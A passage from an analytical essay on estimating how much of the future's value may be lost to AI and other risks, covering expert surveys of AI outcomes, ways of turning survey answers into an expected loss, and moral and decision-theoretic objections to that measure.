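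Hutchinson wasn't sure how far to follow the trend. She still had a strong intuition that the effects of almost everything people do fade over centuries. AI might let dictators live forever, but new technology has often led to the overthrow of those in power, and AI will bring a great deal of new technology. She also saw explanations for the trend that don't show it is correct. Many people who now work on AI don't care especially about the far future and find concentration of power more believable than extinction, so longtermists have an incentive to emphasise concentration of power. She ended up giving risks other than extinction somewhat more weight than before, while worrying that she was deferring to the general mood.

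In a reply to a commenter, she recalled that the researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested in the late 2010s that the gap between an ordinary surviving future and utopia might be much larger than the gap between extinction and that future. People who knew that argument then can't cite it as a new reason to change their priorities now. Another commenter, Tobias Häberli, questioned whether the starting point was typical. He remembered more discussion of positive visions a decade ago, and thought the focus on extinction had been unusually strong two or three years before the post.

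MacAskill replied that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still gave AI safety perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as they gave work on AI-enabled concentration of power. If that is right, the shift in what people discuss could be a reasonable correction that had not yet changed how resources were divided. In his February survey, AI's effects on reasoning and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, biological risks came fifth, AI character sixth, AI wellbeing and rights seventh, and space governance ninth and last. These rankings come from the same small sample, but they suggest that the shift has limits and that even people who worry about concentrated power may not favour the rest of MacAskill's list.

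Evidence of change is clearer in Forethought's research. Its *William MacAskill* page lists publications from February and March 2026 on moral public goods, the character of AI systems, practical projects to prepare for AGI, and when AI should act for the good of society without being asked. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded that February, he argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) announced the week in April when the EA Forum featured his series. Other groups were still starting work on survival. Häberli's organisation, Pivotal, had just announced a biodefence fellowship that he described as more focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects.

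## Estimates of how much value will be lost

Many people have published a probability of doom, but few have estimated how much of the future's value they expect to be lost. MacAskill is an exception, since the figures in his main illustration are close to his own views. He puts survival above 80% and flourishing below 10%, which implies an expected loss of more than 90%.

He says the figure for survival is widely held, citing a survey of AI researchers, forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus, and a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3%. Extinction forecasts don't cover other ways the future could become nearly worthless.

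This omission hardly affects the total, because with flourishing at 0.1, even guaranteed survival would lower the expected loss only from 92% to 90%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the figure for flourishing. No survey supports that figure, which is based on the arguments that near-best futures are rare and that convergence and trade will only sometimes lead to one. Someone who rates Common-sense utopia at 0.8 has little reason to accept a figure of 0.1 for flourishing.

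### A survey question with five answers

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked thousands of AI researchers about good and middling outcomes as well as terrible ones. Respondents suppose that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then say how positive or negative they expect the overall impact on humanity to be in the long run, by dividing their probability among five answers. The best is "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

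For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, according to its *FAQ*. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports results from 2,704 answers to the question about long-run impact. On average, respondents gave a 52% probability to the two good outcomes, 21% to a more or less neutral one and 27% to the two bad ones, including 9% for "extremely bad".

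Müller and Bostrom had offered almost the same five answers in a survey a decade earlier, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Their respondents averaged 24% for "extremely good", 28% for "on balance good", 17% for neutral and 13% for "on balance bad". That leaves 18% for "extremely bad", which the survey equated with existential catastrophe. The two more theoretical groups of respondents gave about a fifth of their probability to this worst outcome, while the two more technical groups gave it less than a tenth.

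AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The most quoted result is still a probability of doom. Respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and another quarter were at or above 25%.

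AI Impacts kept risk out of its invitations and paid respondents to encourage a broad response, since people who fear AI might otherwise be more likely to reply. In 2023, people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of doom as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from a few worried enthusiasts. However, some of the answers came from people who had barely considered the subject, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

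*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, took one of its questions from the 2023 round, where the average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 16.2%. The average for "extremely bad" outcomes in that round was only 9%, although both medians were 5%. Some researchers may think humanity could permanently lose control without an extremely bad result. Or the format may explain the gap, since people who must divide 100% among five answers may put less on the last one. If the first explanation is right, treating every case of extinction or severe disempowerment as a total loss overstates how much value these researchers expect to be lost.

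### Converting the answers into an expected loss

To turn the 2023 averages into an expected fraction of value lost, we need to give each answer a value between 0 and 1. AI Impacts didn't ask for these values, so the table uses two invented sets. The generous set is for someone who thinks many futures are nearly as good as the best one, and the demanding set is for someone who thinks even a future most people would call extremely good usually falls far short of it.

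| Answer | Average probability | Generous value | Contribution to loss | Demanding value | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 0.95 | 0.012 | 0.30 | 0.161 |
| On balance good | 29% | 0.80 | 0.058 | 0.05 | 0.276 |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 0.60 | 0.084 | 0.02 | 0.206 |
| On balance bad | 18% | 0.40 | 0.108 | 0.01 | 0.178 |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
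| Total | 100% | | 0.352 | | 0.911 |

The same answers imply a loss of 35% or 91%, depending on the values assigned to the outcomes. With the demanding values, the largest part of the loss comes from futures that respondents called good on balance. Müller and Bostrom's averages give 39% and 91%, even though their respondents thought the worst outcome twice as likely. If "extremely bad" is worth −1 instead of 0, each loss in the table rises by nine percentage points, and the larger one is then just above 100%.

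The calculation uses averages because the medians add up to only 75%. But averaging can give the wrong expected value if respondents mean different things by the same answer. Suppose half of them give "extremely good" a 40% chance and take it to mean a future worth 0.5, while the other half give it a 6% chance and take it to mean a future worth 0.95. Multiplying the average probability (23%) by the average value (0.725) gives 0.17. The true average contribution to expected value is 0.13, because the respondents who think the outcome more likely have a lower standard for it.

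The researchers did not estimate either total themselves. AI Impacts asked about the impact of AI on humanity, so a neutral answer presumably means that AI leaves the future about as good as it would otherwise be, which could be 0.6 or 0.02 of the best feasible value. The question is therefore closer to a measure of AI's effect than of the total shortfall. It also doesn't mention digital minds or distant galaxies, which account for most of the value on some moral views, and "in the long run" could mean fifty years or a billion.

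Small changes of wording can greatly change the answers to these surveys. In the December 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't fully understand the difference. If answers about technology are this sensitive to wording, the response "on balance good" is a weak basis for a numerical estimate of lost value.

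### Christiano's breakdown

In a 2023 post about his views on doom, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period. These outcomes overlap, with takeover accounting for 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death. The 46% consists of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death from other causes, and 15 for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments.

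Someone who asked Christiano for his probability of "doom" could have heard 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcomes counted as doom. His breakdown doesn't give an expected loss. The loss is 46% if the damaged futures are worth nothing and all the others are as good as possible. It falls to about 35% if the damaged futures keep a quarter of attainable value, and rises to 73% if they keep nothing and the others achieve only half.

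In a more recent public warning, quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This suggests he has become more worried about takeover happening soon, but the warning includes no probability or estimate of how much value would be lost.

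Other recent surveys have mostly asked about a single event or for a general impression. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers answered 60–80%, while others called the risk low or said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews, in which 48.5% of 103 researchers expected AI to be very or fairly good for humanity in the long run and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. These percentages are shares of people, so they can't replace the probabilities in the table. All 103 researchers might have chosen "very good" even if each saw a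 90% chance of a wonderful future and a 10% chance of extinction.

Surveys can also measure how large people expect AI's effects to be without measuring how good they expect them to be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a Forecasting Research Institute panel whose median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Someone who shares that forecast could think AI will make the future either much better or much worse.

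### Why nobody can score these estimates

We can check a forecaster who predicts dated events. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, the people with the most accurate probabilities tend to have the lowest penalties.

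The same method could in principle score an estimate of the fraction of value lost. If the future turned out to lose 60% of attainable value, someone who had expected 50% would get a penalty of 0.01. But nobody will ever be able to measure the actual loss, because most of the value may come over billions of years, and the best feasible future, which sets the ceiling, will almost certainly never happen. A probability of extinction by 2050 is easier to check, though people can score it only if humanity survives.

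Two forecasters with different moral views could both predict every fact about the future correctly and still report very different losses. For example, they might disagree about how much value is lost if a happy society never leaves the solar system. We couldn't choose between their estimates by comparing their track records.

### What surveys could ask instead

A survey could ask for the probability of losing more than 10%, more than 50% and more than 90% of attainable value, an idea that also came up after Bensinger's survey. If X is the fraction lost and never exceeds 1, its expected value is

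$$E[X] = \int_0^1 P(X > t)\,dt$$

Each threshold gives one point on the curve P(X > t), and the area under the curve is the expected loss. Someone who answers 70%, 50% and 20% must have an expected loss between 35% and 60%. If they had answered only for the 50% threshold, the range would be 25% to 75%. People who take futures worse than extinction seriously would also need thresholds above 100%.

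Experts can give graded estimates of AI risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. According to IDM, the experts spread their probability for each risk over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These definitions make the answers much easier to compare than answers about "doom", but the survey covers harm over only a few years. The world could lose $100 billion and recover completely, so a catastrophe by this definition may involve almost no loss of long-run value.

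Asking about thresholds for long-run value would make people's beliefs clearer, but their answers still couldn't be scored. A survey could get around this by separating questions of fact from questions of value. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts and experienced forecasters about specific events and tracks their accuracy. In 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports. Readers could take the probability from forecasters with good records, then give their own estimates of the future's value with and without the event.

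For example, suppose forecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5%. An optimist thinks the future will be worth 0.3 if it happens and 0.9 if it doesn't, so the expected loss is 13%. A pessimist who says 0.1 and 0.2 expects to lose 80.5%. If the forecasters raise their estimate to 10%, the optimist's expected loss rises to 16%, but the pessimist's only to 81%. The two disagree mainly about what happens without a catastrophe, so better forecasts of this event won't bring them much closer.

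Forecasts of nearer-term events could help with that disagreement. A survey might ask whether major powers will agree by 2040 on how to divide resources beyond the solar system, or whether a leader will use AI to cancel elections in a large democracy. Forecasters could build a track record on these questions within a couple of decades. Readers would still have to judge how much each event changes the long-run future, and the estimated loss depends more on that judgement for earlier events.

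## Objections to the measure

### The ceiling depends on ethics

Which feasible future counts as best depends on one's moral view. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, a common-sense utopia loses nearly all attainable value on a linear view but only 20% on each of two bounded views. A critic could fairly object that the measure reflects a person's ethics more than it reflects AI.

The expected fraction of future value lost (L) depends on a moral view, as does any measure that ranks futures. P(doom) needs one to decide which outcomes are "comparably bad" to extinction, and people rarely say which view they used. L is well defined for someone who holds a single moral view that satisfies the axioms, but it is much less clear what someone should do if they are unsure which view is right.

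Averaging the results across the three views assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on all of them. Nothing in the views implies this, because we can choose the 0 and the 1 freely within each view. If we do assume equal gaps and give each view a credence of one third, Common-sense utopia is worth 0.53 on average, a loss of 47%.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give an example of the difficulty of comparing value across moral theories. Suppose we could quadruple the population by halving average wellbeing. Total utilitarians think we should, because total wellbeing would double, and average utilitarians think we shouldn't. To weigh one theory against the other, we need to know which mistake would be worse. Several philosophers think such comparisons are never,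 or almost never, possible.

Others have proposed ways to put theories on one scale:

- Best-to-zero: the gap between the best future and one of zero value is the same on every view.
- Worst-to-zero: the gap between the worst future and one of zero value is the same on every view.
- Range: the gap between the worst and best futures is the same on every view.
- Variance: the spread of value across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the same on every view.
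- Pairwise: we compare two views at a time and look for something they agree on. The linear view and the view with only an upper bound both count suffering without limit, so suffering is plausibly equally bad on both. The two bounded views plausibly agree on how good the best future is.

The table below gives each method's result for a guarantee of Common-sense utopia, using Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative values. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the linear view and the view bounded in both directions, and −10,000 on the view bounded only above. The middle column shows the linear view's share of the combined gap between extinction and the best future.

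| Method | Share from the linear view | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best-to-zero | 33% | 47% |
| Worst-to-zero | 50% | 60% |
| Range | 50% | 60% |
| Variance, first set of probabilities | 53% | 62% |
| Variance, second set of probabilities | 80% | 84% |
| Pairwise | 99.98% | 99.97% |

The variance method needs a probability for each outcome, so it appears twice, once for each of two invented sets of probabilities. The first set makes the best future, Common-sense utopia, extinction and the worst future equally likely. The second gives them probabilities of 1%, 60%, 38.99% and 0.01%, respectively. Changing from one set to the other raises the loss by 22 percentage points.

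The choice of method can also reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one has a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If we treat eutopia and dystopia as the best and worst feasible futures, the best-to-zero method gives a loss of 47% for the cautious option and more than 33,000% for the ambitious one. The pairwise method gives 95% for the cautious option and 50% for the ambitious one. When Moorhouse and MacAskill used variance, the two options were almost equal, with the cautious one slightly better.

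They reject the first three methods because the results depend on the size of the universe. Suppose someone was using the best-to-zero method to decide whether to save one inhabited planet. When astronomers discovered how much of the universe we can affect, that person would have had to cut the weight they gave the linear view to less than a billionth of what it was. It seems absurd that learning about distant galaxies should have this effect.

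MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer variance to the other statistical methods. They want each theory to have an equal say, and they make that idea precise in two ways. Variance is the only method they could derive from reasonable assumptions in both cases. They also recommend fixing the scale once for all decisions. Otherwise, someone might choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A.

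Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible methods give unbounded views more weight, but they acknowledge a way to resist this. Someone with an unbounded view who didn't know how large the universe was would want the most influence in the worlds where people could create the most value. If worlds larger than ours are possible, the unbounded view might have very little influence in ours.

No neutral method for combining moral views has emerged, so a single loss averaged across them isn't very informative. It would be better to report the loss under each view, along with one's credence in that view. The same applies to surveys, because anyone who averages the percentages reported by people with different ethics is using the best-to-zero method, probably without realising it.

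### The deaths of people alive now

If ten billion people live in every century for the next billion years, the future will contain 10¹⁷ people. The eight billion alive today are less than a ten-millionth of that number. If value is the sum of wellbeing, killing everyone alive today and replacing them with equally happy people would hardly change L. A critic in the magazine The Philosopher noted that on MacAskill's approach, the claims of future people can easily outweigh those of present people, even if each future person counts for much less.

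A reader of Forethought's newsletter quoted MacAskill as setting aside some obvious reasons to prevent catastrophes, like "not wanting yourself and all your loved ones to die", while saying they may still be morally important. The reader suspected that he skipped to a "star trek future" because it was less messy to think about.

L, the expected fraction of future value lost, leaves out the reasons for the loss. That is fine in an essay about long-run value, but it could mislead someone who uses L to choose a policy. Suppose rapid AI development has an expected loss of 56% and a 10% chance of killing everyone, while slower development has an expected loss of 57% and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Rapid development could have the lower expected loss if, for example, the AI systems that replaced us were likely to use space well. Someone minimising L would choose rapid development, although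 slower development would prevent 720 million deaths in expectation.

Rights also complicate the measure, because how a harm comes about matters as well as how large it is. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) compares two drivers who put pedestrians at slightly greater risk by speeding. One is rushing an injured person to hospital to spare them chronic pain, while the other only wants to intensify somebody's pleasure. Even if the benefits were equally large, the second driver's speeding would seem much harder to justify. Knutsson thinks imposing a risk is especially hard to justify when the people exposed haven't agreed to it and somebody else receives the benefit.

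L does not account for consent or who bears the risk. The reply is that L ranks outcomes, not actions, so we can agree that an outcome would be better and still think it wrong to bring it about. This is a good defence of the measure, but it means that a lower L is never enough to show that a policy is permissible.

Person-affecting views challenge the measure more directly. On a strict version of these views, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody who exists in both. If humanity dies out, the happy people who would have lived later never exist, so their absence isn't a loss to anyone. Extinction is then bad mainly because of what it does to people alive now, and most of what L measures doesn't matter.

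However, the strict view has an implausible consequence. Large policy changes affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. Within a few generations, a policy that made everyone miserable would produce an entirely different population. Since nobody in that population would have existed under the better policy, the strict view implies that the policy did them no harm. Few people accept this. Many who find person-affecting views attractive hold instead that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. They could still care a great deal about the long-run future, but they would want to measure it differently.

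A practical response is to report both L and a separate figure for harm to people alive now. One way to do this is to count what Knutsson calls "personal disasters", such as serious illnesses. He thinks the deaths in an extinction should count in the same way as other deaths, so eight billion deaths would be eight billion personal disasters. The separate figure should also include people whom AI would save, for instance by curing diseases sooner, or it would be biased towards delay.

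With both figures, we would know that rapid development in the example lowers the expected loss by one percentage point but adds 720 million expected deaths. People with different moral views would still disagree about how to weigh one against the other, but they could see the tradeoff, which L alone doesn't show.

### Spread, risk aversion and irreversible choices

A guaranteed future half as valuable as the best feasible one has an L of 50%, and so does an even chance of extinction or the best feasible future. Most people would much prefer the guarantee, so L seems to leave out something important.

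The definition of value partly answers this objection. A guaranteed future is worth 0.5 only if it is exactly as good as an even gamble between the best future and one worth nothing, so anyone who thinks the guaranteed future is better must give it a higher value. Suppose the guaranteed future has half as many happy people as the best one. Someone who counts each happy life equally would value it at 0.5, but someone who thinks extra lives matter less as the population grows might take the square root of the fraction and value it at 0.71. The guaranteed future would then have a loss of 29%, compared with 50% for the gamble.

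People who reject the independence axiom can object that L, the expected fraction of future value lost, doesn't match how they rank risky futures. They may accept that a future is worth half as much as the best one, on some scale that doesn't depend on gambles, and still give extra weight to the worst outcome whenever there is a risk. For example, they might square the probability of the better outcome before multiplying by its value. An even chance of the best future or a worthless one would then score 0.25, while a guaranteed future worth half as much as the best would score 0.5. L is the same for both, so it can't represent their ranking.

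The spread of possible outcomes affects priorities even for people who don't mind risk. Preventing extinction would recover the whole loss in the gamble, where the probability of survival is 0.5 and flourishing is 1, but none of it in the guaranteed future, where survival is 1 and flourishing is 0.5. Someone who knew only that L was 50% couldn't tell which problem to work on. Reporting the probabilities of several levels of loss, which a survey could ask for, would solve this.

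A related worry is that L treats reversible and irreversible losses alike. Suppose we have to choose between two sets of rules for settling space. One will lead to a future worth 0.8 and the other to one worth 0.2, but we have no idea which. Choosing now gives an expected value of 0.5. If we wait until we know more, we can choose the better rules and get 0.8. Even if waiting carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that destroys all value, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Waiting is better as long as that risk is below 37.5%.

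L reflects the benefit of waiting here, falling from 50% to 28%, but only because we included the later choice in the calculation. A forecaster who assumes that people will keep following their current plans will leave out what they could gain by learning, and so will underestimate how much value an irreversible decision would lose. This is a mistake in using the measure, not a flaw in its definition, but it's easy to make because nobody knows what later generations will learn.

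### Suffering and missing happiness

Knutsson objects to treating missing happiness as a loss. He says it would be unreasonable to call a lifeless planet a disaster, or to call the possibility that it stays lifeless a risk, whereas under L billions of empty galaxies are an enormous loss. He also doubts that positive value exists.

Knutsson's main argument doesn't depend on that doubt. Settling space could create vast numbers of happy beings, but also vast numbers who suffer terribly, perhaps more intensely than any being can today. He calls the happiness a pure benefit because it wouldn't reduce anything bad. It would also go to different individuals from those who suffer. The victims in a terrible future would probably never have existed in a good one, so we can't say that they had a fair chance of happiness and were unlucky. Pursuing a great future therefore means risking extreme suffering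 for some, without their consent, for the pure benefit of others.

This argument would also count against much that people consider acceptable, such as having children. Any child might have a life of agony, and nobody can ask children for consent before they exist. Knutsson observes that not creating a being is an exceptionally effective way to protect it from disaster, and he suggests that not creating somebody may not count as imposing a risk. Someone who thinks ordinary parents do nothing wrong can ask why a small risk of terrible suffering is acceptable for one child but not for a civilisation. One possible answer is that the worst futures could be far worse than any human life, but that is a reason to give those futures a lot of weight rather than to ignore happiness.

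Averages can also hide suffering. The literature on "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, usually includes futures that also contain a great deal of happiness. If goods and bads count equally, a future with 0.9 units of good and no suffering has the same value as one with 1 unit of good and 0.1 units of suffering, so both have an L of 10%. In a civilisation that fills billions of galaxies, that 0.1 could be more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

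L can include futures worse than extinction, because it allows negative values, but the *Better Futures* series says little about them. When a reader raised this in April 2026, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill didn't think such futures were worth ignoring or very unlikely in absolute terms. He said they had left them out to focus their argument on improving futures that were already good.

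This explains the scope of the essays, but it doesn't justify leaving the worst futures out of an estimate of L. MacAskill gives other reasons for making those futures a lower priority. He expects people to miss opportunities to create goods more often than they create bads. He also thinks the risk of astronomical suffering is hard to reduce, and notes that many people who focus on it have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to do so. But he is far from certain that work on the upside matters more, and difficulty is a weak reason to prefer that work, because he also considers difficulty the best argument against work on flourishing.

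L could meet part of the objection by separating missing goods from suffering. Let G be the amount of good in the future, as a share of the good in the best feasible future, and let B be the amount of bad on the same scale. If w is the weight we give to bads, and the best feasible future contains no bads, then

$$L = (1 - E[G]) + w\,E[B]$$

Suppose a forecaster expects G to be 0.6 and B to be 0.02. The loss is 42% if bads and goods count equally, 60% if bads count for ten times as much, and 240% if they count for a hundred times as much. Reporting the two numbers separately lets readers use their own weights.

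The measure doesn't work for people who think that no future could be better than an empty universe. On their view, the best feasible future has a value of 0, the same as extinction, so calculating L means dividing by zero. They need another measure, such as the expected amount of extreme suffering.

Critics such as Knutsson might still agree with MacAskill about some policies. Knutsson thinks that people who want to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally take only actions that don't increase the risk of large-scale, severe suffering. Preventing the worst conflicts and improving political institutions could meet this condition, and MacAskill supports both. They are more likely to disagree about settling space, because it makes both the best and the worst futures possible.

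### Who decides what is best

Most people want to avoid extinction, but they have very different ideas of the best possible future, and L measures loss against that future. This could be dangerous, because a ruler who believed that a free and diverse society would achieve only 1% of what was possible might feel justified in imposing something else, and might cite an L of 99% to make the decision look scientific.

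MacAskill shares the fear of utopian projects. In his view, people today know next to nothing about what the best achievable futures would be like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he raised the question of what a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems would look like, and said he had "no clue".

His alternative is "viatopia", which he explains in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A society in viatopia is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know which career to choose but can see that a good education will keep more options open.

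MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it. He thinks their record is bad, since societies that earlier generations considered perfect often look dystopian to us. Others practice what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", solving the most urgent problems one at a time without a larger plan. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in this, but he doesn't think it will be enough when superintelligent AI creates many huge problems at once. For example, we can't use it to decide whether to develop AI faster to cure diseases sooner, or more slowly to have time to become wiser and more secure.

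To describe viatopia without choosing a final destination, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and designing debates so that better arguments tend to win. The "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity works out what kind of future would be best, is one version of viatopia, but MacAskill allows for others and calls his list provisional.

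The concept of viatopia is a good answer to the objection that anyone who uses L must already know what the best society is. A society could raise its chance of a near-best future from 10% to 20% without being able to describe such a future, just as better laboratories can raise the chance of finding a cure that nobody has thought of yet.

Viatopia isn't neutral between moral views. Some religious and environmental traditions regard growing wealth and technological power as a threat, and people who are certain they already know the truth have little reason to keep other futures possible. Somebody would also have to decide which procedures let the better arguments win. MacAskill wants society to keep its options open, but he also wants the structures of viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These aims conflict because that stability would make any mistake in the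 structures harder to correct.

Aiming for the best could also require making things worse for a while. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus described situations in which the nearest improvement and the ideal lie in opposite directions, so a society has to choose between them. Moorhouse finds it fairly plausible that the strategy with the highest chance of a great future could do harm in most cases. An example would be to centralise power massively and hope that whoever held it used it well. He doesn't think anyone should follow that strategy regardless of the harm. He hopes that improving things step by step and aiming for a great future will mostly involve the same actions, such as preventing the concentration of power.

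The danger of imposing one vision of the future therefore comes mostly from combining L with a rule that we must always minimise it. Without that rule, a high estimate of L does not justify overriding other people. The objection still has some force, because the people most willing to seize power may also be the most willing to adopt such a rule.

### Deep uncertainty

All these calculations assume we can assign probabilities to the distant future, but we might have no good reason to think that flourishing is 0.1 rather than 0.01 or 0.9. We may also be unable to tell whether an action will make the long-run future better or worse. If so, L may have no practical use, since a figure such as 57% would look precise but have almost no evidence behind it.

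The expected value of the best use of resources might not exist. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi point out that some ways of combining moral theories seem to make it larger than any finite number. The ceiling, and therefore L, would then be undefined.

One reply is that we don't need exact probabilities. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord assume precise credences for simplicity, but they consider it plausible that real people's credences are imprecise and think their approach could allow for this. Suppose we put survival at 0.9 but can say only that flourishing is between 0.01 and 0.9. L is then between 19% and just over 99%, which is almost useless as an estimate. Yet a project that raises survival by one percentage point without affecting flourishing is worth doing across the entire range, because it adds between 0.0001 and 0.009 to expected value.

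The range is less helpful when we compare projects. Suppose another project would raise flourishing by 0.001, which adds 0.0009 to expected value. The survival project is better if flourishing is above 0.09 and worse if it is below. Our range includes values on both sides of 0.09, so we can't rank the projects. The calculation still shows what we need to find out, but we would need further evidence or argument to settle it.

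Even the case for the survival project disappears if flourishing could be slightly negative. If our range runs from −0.1 to 0.9, preventing extinction might make things better or worse. The case for the second project also depended on knowing that it would improve the future. If its effect on flourishing could be anything from −0.02 to 0.03, the midpoint is positive, but someone with no reason to favour any part of the range has no reason to act on the midpoint.

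Moorhouse suggests giving weight to long-run effects at least where we can explain how a decision would systematically influence the future. This rules out speculation about whether helping somebody across the road will lead to tyranny a century later, but allows us to consider how a dictator with AI-controlled police might stay in power. Keeping options open is another sensible response, although we could be wrong about which institutions would keep them open.

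MacAskill acknowledges that abstract arguments like his could lead people astray. He says he isn't asking anyone to abandon common sense, especially when following such arguments would mean doing something that seems wrong or harmful. Because the probabilities are so uncertain, L is most useful for checking whether a decision stays the same under all the assumptions we find reasonable. If the decision changes, we can use the calculation to find which assumption matters, but not to decide what to do.
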